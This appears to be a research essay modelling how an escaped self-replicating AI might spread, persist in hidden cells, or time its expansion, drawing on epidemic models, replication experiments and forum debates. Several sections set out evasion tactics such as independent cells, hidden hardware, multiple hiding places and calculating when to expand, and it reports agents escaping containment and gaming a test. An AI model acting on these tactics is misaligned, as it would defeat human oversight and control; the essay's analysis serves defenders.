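Patching protects a machine from an ordinary worm, but an AI worm like the one Guan and colleagues built could return to a cleaned and patched machine with a different attack. The SIS model, which assumes that recovered machines can be reinfected, therefore fits a capable AI better than a model in which recovery brings immunity.

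### When the infection weakens the defence

The equation assumes that defenders remove each copy at the same rate however far the AI has spread. This is reasonable for an ordinary virus, because an infected laptop doesn't stop antivirus companies from working. It could be wrong for a rogue AI in either direction. With b at 1.5, three assumptions about removal give three very different results:

| How defenders respond | Removal rate | Where the infection ends up |
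|---|---|---|
| Same effort per copy at every stage | 1 | 33% of machines |
| More effort as the AI spreads | 1 + 4x | 9% of machines |
| Less effort as the AI takes machines from them | 1 − x | Every machine |

In the last case the equation becomes dx/dt = (b − g)x(1 − x), where g is now the removal rate when the AI is rare. Unless b and g are exactly equal, dx/dt is zero only at x = 0 and x = 1, so the AI either dies out or takes over everything, and an endemic state is impossible.

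An endemic state therefore depends on defenders who stay strong even as the AI gains ground. A localized loss of control has such defenders by definition, but the AI's gains in one place might help it to weaken them. If each captured data centre made the rest easier to capture, the world could move from the first row of the table to the third.

In the middle row, the public pays attention in a crisis and loses interest when things are quiet, which keeps the infection low but doesn't end it.

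### Luck when there are few copies

The equation treats the share of infected machines as a smooth quantity, which doesn't work when only a few copies exist. Someone may delete the first copy before it makes a second, even if R0 is well above 1.

Let q be the chance that the line descending from one copy eventually dies out. The next thing to happen to that copy is either removal, with probability 1/(1 + R0), or replication, with probability R0/(1 + R0). After replication there are two lines, and the chance that both die out is q². So

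q = 1/(1 + R0) + q² × R0/(1 + R0).

For R0 above 1, the probability that a single copy and all its descendants die out is q = 1/R0. If there are n initial copies and their fates are independent, they all die out with probability (1/R0)ⁿ. With an R0 of 1.5, that is 67% for a single copy and under 2% for ten.

Real outbreaks often spread less evenly than the calculation above assumes. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), which simulates infections passing between AI agents, uses a standard measure of unevenness called the dispersion parameter, k. When k is well below 1, most carriers infect nobody and a few infect many, which epidemiologists call superspreading. The calculation above corresponds to a k of 1. If k is 0.1 and the average is still 1.5, an outbreak that starts from one copy dies out 93% of the time, and one that starts from ten copies dies out about half the time. An escaped AI might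 well spread this unevenly, because a copy that reached a large data centre could launch far more copies than one on a desktop computer. Most escapes would then die out, but the few that survived would grow very quickly.

Chance can also end an infection that has settled at a steady level. On an isolated network of 20 machines with an R0 of 1.5, the model settles at about seven infected machines, and random variation ends the infection after about 16 average copy lifetimes, or about five months if each copy lasts ten days. On a network of 200 machines, this takes about two million lifetimes, or more than 50,000 years. So an AI that couldn't leave a small office network would probably disappear without any special effort, but one that could spread throughout a large company's network would not.

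### Networks with hubs

All of this assumes that any copy can reach any machine, which has never been true of computer viruses. *Measuring and modeling computer virus prevalence* (1993), an IBM study of virus incidents in a large group of PCs, found that only a small fraction of known viruses had caused an incident. One reason was that many were below the epidemic threshold. The viruses that did spread grew more slowly than exponentially, which the study attributed to people exchanging software mainly with others nearby.

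The pattern of links can also make an infection much harder to eliminate. Suppose one central machine, the hub, is linked to 10,000 others that have no links to one another. An infected machine passes the infection across each of its links an average of 0.02 times before someone cleans it. Each of the other machines therefore infects far fewer than one machine, but the hub infects about 200. Together, those 200 reinfect the hub about four times, so the infection persists. For a hub with d links, this happens once the average per link exceeds 1/√d, which is 0.01 here.

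The same idea works for networks of any shape. *Got the Flu (or Mumps)?* (Prakash, Chakrabarti and colleagues, 2010) showed that, for a wide range of spreading models, a network's structure affects the threshold only through one number, the largest eigenvalue of the table that records which nodes are linked to each other. The larger this eigenvalue, the lower the threshold. For the hub above, the eigenvalue is 100.

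The best-known result concerns scale-free networks, in which most nodes have few links and a few have enormous numbers. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani, in *Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks*, found that the threshold vanishes as such a network grows, so even a very weak infection can persist. It will be rare, though. In their model every node has at least m links, and an infection with rate λ per link settles at a share of roughly 2e^(−1/mλ). Take m = 3, which makes the average six links:

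| Infection rate per link (λ) | If every node has six links | On a scale-free network |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Dies out | Settles at about 7% |
| 0.05 | Dies out | Settles at about 0.3% |

Real networks are finite, so no machine can have unlimited connections. A companion paper, *Epidemic dynamics and endemic states in complex networks*, recovers the usual threshold when the number of links per node is effectively limited. The threshold on a real network with big hubs is therefore probably low, but not zero.

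Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani wanted to explain why computer viruses lasted so long while never infecting more than a tiny fraction of computers. In records of 814 viruses from 1996 to 2000, a strain typically lasted six to nine months if it infected program files and about 14 months if it was one of the other two types, even though antivirus software usually appeared within days or weeks of the first report. Hubs would explain both the long lifetimes and the low infection levels.

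For an AI, the hubs might be cloud providers, code-sharing sites or software repositories like the one OpenAI's agents used as a message board in July. Securing hubs breaks the loop and does far more good than securing the same number of machines at random. Cleaning a hub without securing it achieves much less, as OpenAI found when agents returned to its rebuilt repository.

### Two worms

The WannaCry worm of 2017 shows how fast an infection can spread when many machines share a weakness. It encrypted hundreds of thousands of systems within days and disrupted Britain's National Health Service. Guan and colleagues point out that a patch for the flaw had been available for months. But a patch lowers R0 only on the machines where somebody installs it, and another worm, NotPetya, then exploited the same flaw and caused more than $10 billion of damage.

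Conficker, a worm from 2008, is a better example of persistence. It infected as many as 15 million machines at first, according to CyberScoop's *Conficker worm still spreading despite being nearly 10 years old*. Defenders then took over the internet addresses that it contacted for instructions, which let them count the infected machines and kept its makers from using them. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) used records from this takeover to study how quickly people cleaned their computers. Although the worm's makers had abandoned it, the paper found that nearly a million machines were still infected six years after the takeover.

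In the median country, the number of infected machines fell by 37% a year, or by half about every 18 months. At that rate, a million infections would take almost 30 years to fall to one. The SIS model, in which a rare infection shrinks at the rate g(1 − R0), offers two possible explanations for the slow decline. If the worm had stopped spreading, owners were taking more than two years on average to remove it. If R0 was still 0.9, owners were removing it ten times as fast, but new infections were replacing nine tenths of the machines they cleaned. The security firm Trend Micro counted over 2.5 million successful infections in 2017, so the worm was apparently still spreading to some extent.

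Several countries ran national campaigns to speed up the clean-up, but according to The Register (2015), the researchers were disappointed to find no evidence that the leading ones had made a difference. Technological development and the use of unlicensed software explained much of the variation between countries. Asghari and colleagues suggested that some of the clean-up came from people upgrading Windows or buying new computers.

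Security specialists still find similar old infections in industrial systems. *We Wrote an Academic Paper on Conficker in 2026* (2026) describes old Windows machines in critical infrastructure where companies are installing network monitoring for the first time in years. These machines are much harder to update than office PCs.

Conficker persisted without any intelligence and, in its later years, without anyone controlling it. This is good evidence that software can become endemic. It is weaker evidence about AI, because Conficker could run on any neglected Windows PC and used almost none of its resources, whereas a capable model needs expensive chips whose owners have more reason to notice what is running on them.

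### Where Palisade's 13,000 copies come from

Palisade Research, which ran the replication experiments of May 2026, also built a public simulator that extrapolates from them. In one scenario, Anthropic's Claude Opus makes 13,000 copies in twelve hours, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*. The researchers stress that this figure is an upper limit.

It is easy to reproduce the figure. Suppose each copy attacks one new machine every 45 minutes, the middle of the range in the experiments, and succeeds 81% of the time. The number of copies is then multiplied by 1.81 in every round. Twelve hours contain 16 rounds, and 1.81¹⁶ is about 13,300. Changing one assumption at a time shows what produces the result:

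| Assumption | Copies after twelve hours |
|---|---|
| Unlimited targets, and every copy is as able as Opus | About 13,000 |
| Only 500 suitable machines exist | At most 500 |
| A copy finds a suitable machine in one round out of ten | 3 or 4 |
| The copies succeed 19% of the time | About 65 |

The most important assumption is that every copy always has another suitable machine to attack, which Air and colleagues expect to be the hardest step outside the laboratory. In the last row, Opus was installing Qwen, whose own success rate was 19%, so the 65 copies come from one Opus that keeps attacking while its Qwen copies spread more slowly.

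Removal barely affects the simulator's result, because twelve hours is too short for a typical company to notice anything. If defenders took ten days to delete each copy and targets never ran out, R0 would be about 260. They would have to delete every copy within about 55 minutes to bring R0 down to 1. No human team could do that, so at this speed the outcome depends almost entirely on the supply of targets. If a copy found a suitable machine less than about once every eight days, R0 would be below 1 even with the ten-day delay.

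### What invasive species add

Many plants and animals that people carry to new places fail to establish themselves, and ecologists have several explanations that carry over to AI.

One is the number of introductions. With an R0 of 1.5, a single escaped copy has a one-in-three chance of founding a lasting population, but five separate escapes give an 87% chance that at least one will. A steady supply of escaped copies can also maintain a population that would otherwise die out. *Evolutionary AI Control* (Cadotte, 2026) proves that when unauthorized copies come from a growing authorized population, their total can rise even if each leaves fewer than one successor on average. If ten new copies escape every month, each lasts a month and R0 is 0.75, there will be about 40 at any time. If those 40 were deleted, the population would build up again, because new copies would keep escaping from the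 organization.

Small populations also face a disadvantage that the epidemic model leaves out. In 1932 the ecologists Allee and Bowen found that goldfish in a group survived longer than a goldfish on its own. When animals depend on one another for defence, hunting or finding mates, a population below some minimum size shrinks and one above it grows. Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect, and it is one reason species have a minimum viable population.

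The same could be true of AI agents that work better in teams. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, model agents that cooperate on break-ins to obtain computers for more agents. If a joint attempt succeeds, the population grows by a fraction κ. In the same period, it loses a fraction μ of its members whether the attempt succeeds or not. It therefore grows only if the chance of success, p, is greater than μ/κ. They assume that a larger population N has a better chance:

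p(N) = 1 − (1 − p₀)(N/N₀)^(−β)

Here p₀ is the chance for a tested population of size N₀, and β measures how much extra agents help. In their illustration, 16 agents succeed 10% of the time but need 20% to maintain their numbers, so a laboratory that tested 16 would see the population shrink. With β at 0.035, the chance reaches 20% at about 463 agents, and any larger population grows.

The critical size is sensitive to β. Doubling β lowers the critical size from 463 to 86, and halving it raises the critical size to more than 13,000. Crawley and Tanaka don't claim to know β's real value. They note that OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematics problem, but its published multi-agent results on cybersecurity tasks only go up to 16 agents. Their model assumes that computers and credentials never run short and that a bigger population is no easier to detect. If the supply were limited,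 a population above the critical size would eventually stop growing, as it does in the SIS model.

A long quiet period is poor evidence that an escaped AI is harmless. Invasive species often stay rare for years before they expand. Part of this lag comes from exponential growth itself. Ten copies of an AI that double every month would take ten months to reach about 10,000, and for most of that time they would be easy to overlook. In other cases, the population expands only after conditions change. For a rogue AI, the change might be a better open-weight model, a fall in the price of chips or a newly discovered flaw in common software, any of which could raise R0 from 0.9 to 1.1. An AI that was hiding on purpose would look much the same from outside.

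The lag matters because eradication works best early. Suppose a response team can delete 100 copies a day and the AI's numbers grow by 10% a day. The team can eradicate the AI if it starts when there are fewer than 1,000 copies. Above that, the AI adds copies faster than the team can delete them, even though it is no more capable than before. Growing unchecked from one copy, the AI would take about ten weeks to reach 1,000. If its numbers doubled every day, the threshold would be 100 copies, and the AI would pass it within a week, before the median company had noticed an intrusion.

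When eradication fails, managers usually try to keep the species out of places that matter. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) applies this to "feral" agents, which keep running after their owners die, on digital infrastructure that nobody can switch off. It suggests that companies could refuse to serve such an agent, for example by freezing its money. This would limit the harm without shutting the agent down, but only if the agent needs something from those companies.

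Gruetzemacher describes a more unusual proposal by Vermeer to use "digital vermin", AI programs that would rapidly occupy computers ahead of a rogue AI and compete with it for resources. In the SIS model, this reduces the share of free machines, which has the same effect as securing them. Vermeer is unsure whether the vermin could compete, and someone would have to remove them afterwards.

### How much anyone has measured

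Researchers have only recently begun to apply these models to AI agents, and most of the work is about harmful text or behaviour spreading among existing agents rather than AI systems copying their own weights.

*AgentWorm* (2026) tests malicious instructions that an agent writes into its own configuration file and passes on in conversation. Attacks on five models succeeded between 40% and 84% of the time, and no agent removed the instructions on its own in 90 follow-up trials. The paper uses an SIS model to project the spread among 40,000 agents that each contact five others per cycle. In this projection, the infection settles at 95–97% of agents if people clean 5% of infected agents each cycle, and at 37–58% if they clean half. If each agent contacts only one other per cycle, cleaning half ends the infection.

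*AgentWorm* concludes that more frequent cleaning can't contain the infection by itself, but its own formula doesn't quite support that. Cleaning more than about two thirds of infected agents per cycle would end the infection for the most resistant model, and cleaning more than about 81% would end it for the least resistant. Those targets are demanding but not impossible for an automated defence. The contact and cleaning rates are also assumptions, so the projection shows how the formula behaves more than it predicts real outcomes.

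Behaviour can spread without a malicious program. In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese company Tencent gave agents 20 ordinary tasks, then repeated the tasks with another model's unsafe work already under way. They report harmful actions in 0–5% of the ordinary runs and 40–95% of the others. An agent that almost never starts something dangerous may readily continue what another has started, which resembles what happened on the message board in July. But the researchers tested only one handover, and they say they did not demonstrate a cascade.

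Nobody seems to have published an estimate of R0 for an AI copying itself among defended machines. Guan and colleagues came closest to watching a whole outbreak. Their worm's growth was roughly linear at first, then slowed as it ran out of easy targets. But nobody was removing copies, so the experiment couldn't measure where spread and removal would balance.

### A pathogen that plans

One objection to all these models is that a rogue AI, unlike a pathogen, could plan. A pathogen's R0 changes through mutation and selection, but a rogue AI could study why an attack had failed, write better tools and send them to every copy. Its R0 might therefore stay below 1 only temporarily.

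Whether the AI survives long enough to improve depends on how many copies it starts with. Suppose R0 is 0.75, each copy lasts a week, and the AI increases its infection rate by 5% a month. R0 would reach 1 after about six months. By then, a population of 1,000 would have shrunk to about 35 and would start to recover. A population of 30 would be down to about one, and chance losses would probably eliminate it. Removing copies early is therefore even more valuable when the AI can improve than when it can't.

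Defenders can also learn, and they can change the environment in ways that an epidemic's victims can't, such as patching a flaw on millions of machines, disconnecting a network or withdrawing a model. They can also automate their defenses. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 467*, expects the internet to become a complex ecology of attacking and defending agents, and suggests that people may need to release AI systems that act like white blood cells. If both sides improve at the same rate, R0 stays the same. If the AI's infection rate grows by 10% a month and the removal rate by 5%, R0 doubles in about 15 months.

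The threshold still applies to an AI that plans, because its numbers grow only while it gains copies faster than it loses them. But because it can plan, nobody can measure R0 once and rely on the answer. Hubs still matter, and probably matter more, since an AI that understood the network would look for them instead of reaching them by chance. The calculations about luck hold for a single careless copy but are less reassuring about an AI that prepares its escape, because it could launch ten or a hundred copies at once and choose machines that nobody watches.

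The endemic level of 1 − 1/R0 is the least reliable result, because it depends on constant rates, and both sides would be trying to change them. It also treats all machines as alike, but an AI on 1% of the world's computers could hold anything from neglected office PCs to most of the chips that can run an advanced model.

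## Whether an escaped AI could survive without winning

A rogue AI of roughly human ability might be nearly impossible to get rid of and still never become a serious rival to companies and governments. This is the clearest case for a lasting, localized loss of control. The AI might be running in dozens of countries at once, so the loss would be "localized" only in the sense that everyone else would still control their own AI systems.

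### An argument on a forum

The position took shape in an online exchange about Charbel-Raphaël Segerie's 2024 post *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*. The post warned that the world was approaching a point of no return. Segerie expected the number of self-replicating AI systems to level off eventually, but thought they might then persist like an endemic virus.

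In the opening reply, the AI researcher Richard Ngo wrote that AI systems of about human ability would be stuck at the fringes of society, constantly evading attempts to find them, and that any operation big enough to spend serious money would also have to fool the police. Ngo conceded that superintelligent systems could manage all this, but was much more worried about the millions of AI systems that people would deploy on purpose, some of them on very sensitive work. Researchers had originally proposed autonomous replication as an easily measured benchmark that roughly tracks more dangerous abilities, and Ngo thought people had since mistaken it for a major threat in itself.

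Later in the thread, Ngo argued that the more work rogue AI systems do, the easier they are to detect and shut down. Ngo expected their crimes to be hard to prevent, but thought it would be relatively easy to stop them from spending the proceeds on hardware. Another participant doubted this, since it would mean policing everyone who buys or rents an eight-chip server. Someone else said they had rented three such servers the week before without an identity check.

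Hjalmar Wijk gave the fullest account of how an escaped AI might survive. Even with money, Wijk argued, a rogue AI would still have to get chips, set them up and avoid the people looking for it. But there are huge numbers of untracked chips around the world, in gaming computers as well as data centres. The AI could pay people to buy them in shops, have online orders delivered through intermediaries or set up fake AI startups. If the United States and its allies began confiscating gaming chips, the AI would need only a few countries with laxer rules. It could keep its hardware with data-centre operators who ask few questions, or in ordinary office buildings. It could also split into dozens or hundreds of separate cells, each with its own security arrangements, so that no single raid would end it. Wijk thought much of this would be challenging but none of it would require superhuman ability.

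Wijk was defending a narrow claim, which is that such systems "might be difficult to fully shut down" even with countries working together to remove them. Wijk expressly declined to claim that:

- **Rogue AI systems could get 5% or more of the world's GPUs**, or as many as a well-funded lawful organization. Wijk thought the world could shut them out of most of the supply, and that their position would worsen as people took more care over who got newer chips.
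- **These skills alone would let an AI take over or do significant damage.** That would probably require much greater abilities, many more resources or an existing role somewhere like the military.
- **People should focus on disasters caused by "somewhat dumb" agents copying themselves.**

Ngo and Wijk disagree about how easily the authorities could cut off the supply of chips, but their arguments otherwise fit together fairly well. A stable outcome requires something to keep the population small and something to keep it above zero. Ngo argues that growth would be limited because it attracts attention, and Wijk argues that some cells would always be hard to find.

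To survive without winning, an escaped AI must also be able to survive without growing. *Can't we just unplug it?* lists six properties that make a system hard to switch off: speed, imperceptibility, robustness, people's dependence on it, its ability to defend itself, and expansion. An AI could in principle survive with only the first five. But the essay calls expansion a common and natural way to get all the others, and spare copies make an AI more robust. They also make it easier to notice, so an AI whose only goal was survival would have to decide how many copies were worth the risk.

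Segerie doubts that the population would stay small. If people can't kill an agent, Segerie expects selection pressure to push it towards a full takeover eventually. Segerie puts a 60% probability on an irreversible, gradual loss of control once AI systems can adapt fully, which includes hiding successfully and resisting shutdown. However, which AI systems survive depends on what the authorities do. If they shut down the largest operations first, the surviving systems will tend to be the ones that stay small. Selection would favour takeover only if the protection a system gained by growing outweighed the added attention from the authorities.

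### Finding the last cell

Suppose a rogue AI has 100 cells, and a year-long campaign has a 95% chance of finding each one. If those chances are independent, the campaign will miss five cells on average, and the chance that it finds all 100 is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6%. The campaign would need a 99.3% chance of finding each cell to have an even chance of finding them all. If five cells survive and their number doubles every three months, there will be 80 a year later.

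The independence assumption favours the AI. Cells that run copies of one model may choose similar suppliers and make similar mistakes, so a method that exposes one cell could expose many. Investigators who seize a running cell may also get its weights, which would let them run the AI thousands of times to see where it tends to hide. Wijk's argument works only if the cells can make their habits different enough, and nobody has tested whether copies of one model can do that.

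Cells also cost money, because each needs a complete copy of the model and the hardware to run it. At the lowest rent for Wijk's hypothetical 10-terabyte model, 100 cells would cost about $380 million a year. With an open-weight model that fits on a single server, they would cost about $19 million a year. An escaped AI could therefore afford more cells by using a small model, which would make it harder to eradicate but less able to compete with lawful developers.

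### A scenario with a million rogue AIs

Alvin Ånestrand, who writes a blog on AI forecasting, gave numerical estimates for such a world in *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline* (2025). The scenario branches off from *AI 2027*, in which a fictional company called OpenBrain builds increasingly capable models. In Ånestrand's version, the first AI able to replicate itself across the cloud appears in early 2026. The first wave of rogue AI systems begins about six months later, when a developer releases the weights of a capable enough model. Some people deploy it carelessly, and others deliberately send out copies with starting money and a mission.

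There are about 100,000 rogue instances by November 2026 and about one million by early 2027. If that tenfold rise takes five months, the population doubles every six or seven weeks. In November, 70% of the instances are trying to earn money, 20% are state-launched cyberweapons, 7% have miscellaneous goals and 3% are trying to cause destruction.

These totals include many instances that most people would not call rogue. Most of the instances that earn money send it to accounts belonging to whoever launched them, and many still follow instructions. Ånestrand counts them because nobody can control them any longer. That would make them a loss of control, but an AI that keeps sending its owner money is quite different from one that acts under no human's direction.

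The main limit on the population is the size of the model. Ånestrand began by expecting larger effects, but wrote in a comment that Agent-2, the roughly human-level model behind most of the later instances, is too big for more than a few million rogue copies to run. Wijk's hypothetical model, which runs 300 agents on 160 H100 chips, gives a rough idea of why. The last column assumes, purely for illustration, that all the world's AI chips together are equivalent to 20 million H100s:

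| Rogue instances | H100s needed | Rent per year | Share of the world's chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | about 370 | $9 million | 0.002% |
| 100,000 | 53,000 | $1.3 billion | 0.3% |
| 1 million | 533,000 | $12.8 billion | 2.7% |
| 3 million | 1.6 million | $38 billion | 8% |

Each instance costs about $1.46 an hour, but a few million of them would use a share of the world's chips that would be hard to miss. If the model were smaller, more instances could run without being noticed.

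Enforcement also limits rogue AI systems. Governments set up teams to hunt them and begin monitoring computing power. AI companies help governments remove the most harmful instances first. Later, cloud companies have to check their customers' identities thoroughly. The rogue systems can't escape these pressures by training better models. They can improve their scaffolding and fine-tune the weights they have, but they remain well behind the leading companies.

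Nobody eliminates the rogue instances, because that would mean shutting down most data centres, which the world economy couldn't withstand. Some people also profit from them. Cloud providers lobby against the identity checks, and a few countries welcome the extra labour. When one provider realizes that its customer may be a highly capable AI, the provider or a rogue employee copies the weights and sells access to them instead of telling the authorities. This is one way Agent-2 reaches the public. The rogue population persists, but Agent-2 soon replaces most of the older instances.

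Before writing the timeline, Ånestrand compared four other stories about escaped AI in *What if Agent-4 breaks out*. In the two where the AI clearly defeats humanity, it has advantages well beyond the ability to copy itself. One AI keeps improving mainly inside the company that built it, the other takes over a billion devices, and both have advanced robots. In the story where several weaker AI systems leak onto the internet, they are one of many causes of upheaval. The early rogue AI systems in Ånestrand's own timeline are also "too dumb to be a major concern", until a far more capable model escapes in October 2027. These stories are fiction, and Ånestrand was not trying to judge which was most plausible, but they suggest that even writers of takeover stories don't think copying is enough for an AI to defeat humanity.

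### What had happened by December 2026

The scenario's November has now passed, so it is possible to compare parts of it with events:

| In the timeline | In reality by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| An AI that can replicate across the cloud exists in early 2026 | In May, an open-weight model copied itself across four machines, three of them deliberately vulnerable |
| Public weights set off a wave of rogue AI in mid-2026 | No known wave |
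| Most rogue AI systems live by earning money | Claude Opus 4.7 earned nothing in four test runs in the spring |
| About 100,000 rogue instances in November | No confirmed case of an AI sustaining itself outside its operator's machines |

Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, made much the same distinction in October. By then, AI systems had broken out of their test environments and into other organizations, but full escape and insider infiltration remained hypothetical. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) counted three major incidents of agents getting out of containment by early September, and objected to calling the agents "rogue" because the word makes software sound human. The objection is reasonable for the July agents, which were trying to score well on a test and were running on OpenAI's own hardware.

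The timeline was therefore roughly right about when the ability to replicate would appear, but it predicted a population of replicating AIs too early. The missing step is most likely a way to pay for hardware or find enough of it to steal, since capable weights are public and one person could set a copy loose. A delay of some months is only weak evidence that such a population will never appear.

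It is unlikely that 100,000 instances of a large model are running unnoticed, since they would need tens of thousands of data-centre chips and the scenario has them committing fraud and attacking infrastructure. A few copies of a small model, however, could be running on neglected servers without anyone having found them, and they would fit the middle position just as well.

### How much computing power would matter

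How large a share of the world's AI chips would be dangerous depends on what the AI wants to do with it. To compete with lawful developers, it would have to train models as good as theirs. Suppose a leading company has a fifth of the chips and trains a new model in three months. A rogue population with 2.7% would take almost two years to repeat the run, even if every instance stopped working to free its chips for training. With 0.3%, it would take nearly 17 years. With Wijk's 5%, it would take a year, which is slow but approaches a competitive pace.

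The comparison changes if lawful developers slow down. One participant in the 2024 exchange thought that quite powerful AI systems in the wild might make a serious attempt at a slowdown 20% less likely to work. Rogue AIs that are harmless while companies race ahead could give those companies a reason not to stop, because a pause would let the rogue AIs catch up. They could therefore affect decisions about the most advanced AI without coming close to building it. Ngo replied that a world able to coordinate on a big slowdown could probably also throttle rogue agents. The other participant agreed this would reduce the risk, but thought cutting them off completely might be considerably harder than slowing down.

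### Harm without growth

An escaped AI wouldn't need a large share of the world's chips to do damage. About 700 agents took part in the July attack that broke into Hugging Face, a well-known technology company. Running them on Wijk's hypothetical model would have taken about 370 chips, or 0.002% of the world total in the illustration above. The reported damage was modest, but the agents weren't trying to cause any.

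In Ånestrand's scenario, the 3% of instances with destructive goals come to about 3,000 in November. They attack power grids, water treatment plants and ports, but most of the attacks fail because the instances are only about as good at hacking as a human professional. They do more harm when they attack targets that human criminals usually leave alone, such as disaster-relief operations, which have weaker defences. Later, terrorists use a small cluster of Agent-2 instances to develop a biological weapon. The work takes several months because the group has outdated equipment and limited means of running experiments. More copies of the AI would not solve that problem, so the danger from biological weapons depends much more on the model's ability, and on the people with a laboratory, than on the number of copies.

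A commenter on *We might be dropping the ball on autonomous replication* thinks self-replicating AI could wreck the internet about as badly as a major solar flare would, but doesn't expect it to cause an overall loss of control straight away without widespread robotics. Banks might fail, and people might prize computers that had been offline since before the event, as they prize steel made before the first nuclear explosions. Damage on this scale would need far more skill or far more copies than the July agents had. Humans would still be in charge after such a disaster, and in Apollo's taxonomy it would probably count as a Bounded loss of control.

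Even a low annual risk adds up if nobody can remove the AI. If a small rogue population has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, the chance over 20 years is about 33%, even if the population's share of the world's computing power stays the same.

### Gangs and insurgencies

Wijk supports the claim about cells by noting that insurgent groups and hacker networks have been very difficult to eliminate, even when governments devoted enormous resources to it. Wijk gives no examples, but there are many. In January 2021, police in several countries seized the servers behind Emotet, a network of infected computers that criminals used to spread other malware, but it was back by November. The FARC, a guerrilla movement, fought the Colombian government for half a century without taking power. Most of its members disarmed after a peace agreement in 2016, but dissident groups kept fighting.

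The examples that come to mind are the ones that lasted, though, and many gangs and armed groups disappear within a few years and are forgotten. Holding territory can also make a group easier to destroy. The Tamil Tigers controlled much of northern Sri Lanka and had a small navy, but the army defeated them in 2009. An AI in control of a data centre would be similarly exposed, because its opponents would know where to attack.

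A rogue AI has some advantages over these groups. It doesn't have to recruit members, its copies don't age, and a stored copy can restart the whole movement. But it needs chips, electricity and usually a network connection, while guerrillas can live on what a village can spare. Investigators who capture one copy can also learn how all the others are likely to think, whereas a captured guerrilla may know only a few comrades.

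Criminal networks rarely try to replace the state, partly because they live off an economy that the state keeps running. The 70% of Ånestrand's instances that earn money would similarly depend on customers, cloud companies and a working payment system. They might resist removal for years without having a reason to attempt a takeover. The 3% with destructive goals would not have this reason for restraint.

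Insurgents want to replace the state, and sometimes they succeed after years of merely surviving. The Taliban lost power in Afghanistan in 2001, fought much richer and better-armed opponents for two decades, and retook the country in 2021 as the last foreign troops were leaving. For most of that time, the war could have passed for an expensive stalemate. It ended because one side stopped supporting the war, and a rogue AI that could keep surviving might be able to wait for its opponents to do the same.

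## Whether an escaped AI would expand at once or lie low

The longer a rogue AI hides, waiting for its opponents to lose interest, the more likely it is to be found, and everyone else's AI systems keep improving while it waits. If it expands at once, people will probably notice, and it will have had no time to prepare. The choice matters for containment because an AI that is lying low looks much the same from outside as a contained one.

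### What a year of hiding costs

Suppose a hidden AI has a 5% chance of discovery each month, and discovery is the end of it. Its chance of staying hidden for a year is 0.95¹², or 54%, and for two years it is 29%. Suppose also that an attempt to expand today would have a 10% chance of getting beyond anyone's power to stop, and that quiet preparation would raise that to 30% after one year and 40% after two:

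| When it expands | Chance it is still hidden | Chance that expansion then works | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 100% | 10% | 10% |
| After one year | 54% | 30% | 16% |
| After two years | 29% | 40% | 12% |

With these numbers, the AI does best by waiting about a year. Another month in hiding is worth the risk only if it raises the chance of success by more than about 5% of its current value.

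The table assumes that defences and rival AI systems do not improve while the escaped AI waits. If they improve enough over the year to halve the AI's chances, the 30% becomes 15% and the overall chance from waiting falls to 8%, so the AI should expand at once. The two strategies are equally good when the cut is about 38%. Fast-improving rivals therefore give an escaped AI a reason to attempt expansion early, though most of these attempts would fail.

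An escaped AI is also more likely to be discovered if it runs on more machines. If each machine has a 0.5% chance per month of giving it away, an AI on ten machines has a 55% chance of getting through a year unnoticed. On 100 machines the chance is 0.2%, so an AI that expands will struggle to stay hidden.

Separate hiding places would make waiting less risky. If the AI had three, each with an independent 54% chance of lasting the year, there would be a 90% chance that at least one survived. Waiting would then be better than expanding, even if rivals halved the AI's chances. This assumes, as with Wijk's cells, that finding one hiding place doesn't help investigators find the others.

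### Saving an advantage for a better moment

Governments face a similar choice when they know of a secret flaw in another country's computers. They can use it now and probably reveal it, or keep it and risk that someone fixes it first. *Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) models this decision with two probabilities. Persistence (P) is the chance that the flaw will still be usable next year if the government doesn't use it now. Stealth (S) is the chance that it will still be usable next year if the government does.

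The owner knows how much is at stake this year but not how much will be at stake in later years, so the best policy is to act only when the stakes reach some threshold. If q is the chance that they reach it in a given year, G is the average gain when they do, and w is the value today of a gain of 1 next year, the flaw is worth

V = qG / (1 − wP + qw(P − S)).

Suppose a die roll sets the stakes each year, w is 0.9, and using the flaw halves its chance of lasting. If P is only 10%, the owner should use the flaw whatever the roll. If P is 100%, the owner should wait for a 4 or higher. Waiting is even more worthwhile when a few events matter far more than the rest. With P at 90%, the owner should wait for a 3 or higher, but if the stakes for the six rolls are 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, the owner should wait for a 5 or higher.

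An actor should be patient if its advantage will last, if using that advantage would expose the actor, and if rare events offer much larger gains than ordinary ones. All three conditions could hold for a well-hidden AI. Open expansion would reveal the AI, and a war or a financial crisis might give it a far better opportunity than a normal week.

Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, illustrates the opposite case. It relied on four previously unknown software flaws, and a fix for any of them might have stopped it from working, so its makers had good reason to use it quickly.

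Faster patching should also push a hidden AI to act sooner, because it could lose its access by waiting. This is probably still good for defenders, who would face a less prepared opponent and would know it was there.

Nobody has the numbers needed to apply the model to an escaped AI. Paulson and Griffin's *Better Timing of Cyber Conflict* offers a rival version, partly because some of the original model's quantities are hard to measure even for ordinary cyberweapons. The original model also treats the stakes as determined by chance, but a capable AI might be able to cause the crisis it was waiting for.

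### Reasons to hurry

Writers on AI risk have often expected a dangerous AI to lie low at first. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, describes what Bostrom called a treacherous turn, in which an AI behaves well while it is weak and dangerously once it is strong. People would shut down or modify an AI that revealed bad motives, so an AI with such motives has a reason to hide them until people can no longer stop it.

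*Can the AI afford to wait?*, a forum post, questions whether an AI would lie low. If the AI is still in training, further training could replace its goals, or the company could abandon the model. The post suggests that such an AI would weigh how fast its goals are decaying against how fast its chances of a successful takeover are improving. The first takeover attempt might then come from a weaker AI than people expect, and be easier to defeat.

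Escape removes much of this pressure to act quickly. Nobody can retrain weights on a machine they haven't found, so an escaped AI's goals are fairly safe from being changed. Discovery and better models still threaten it, but it can wait longer than a copy of itself inside the company.

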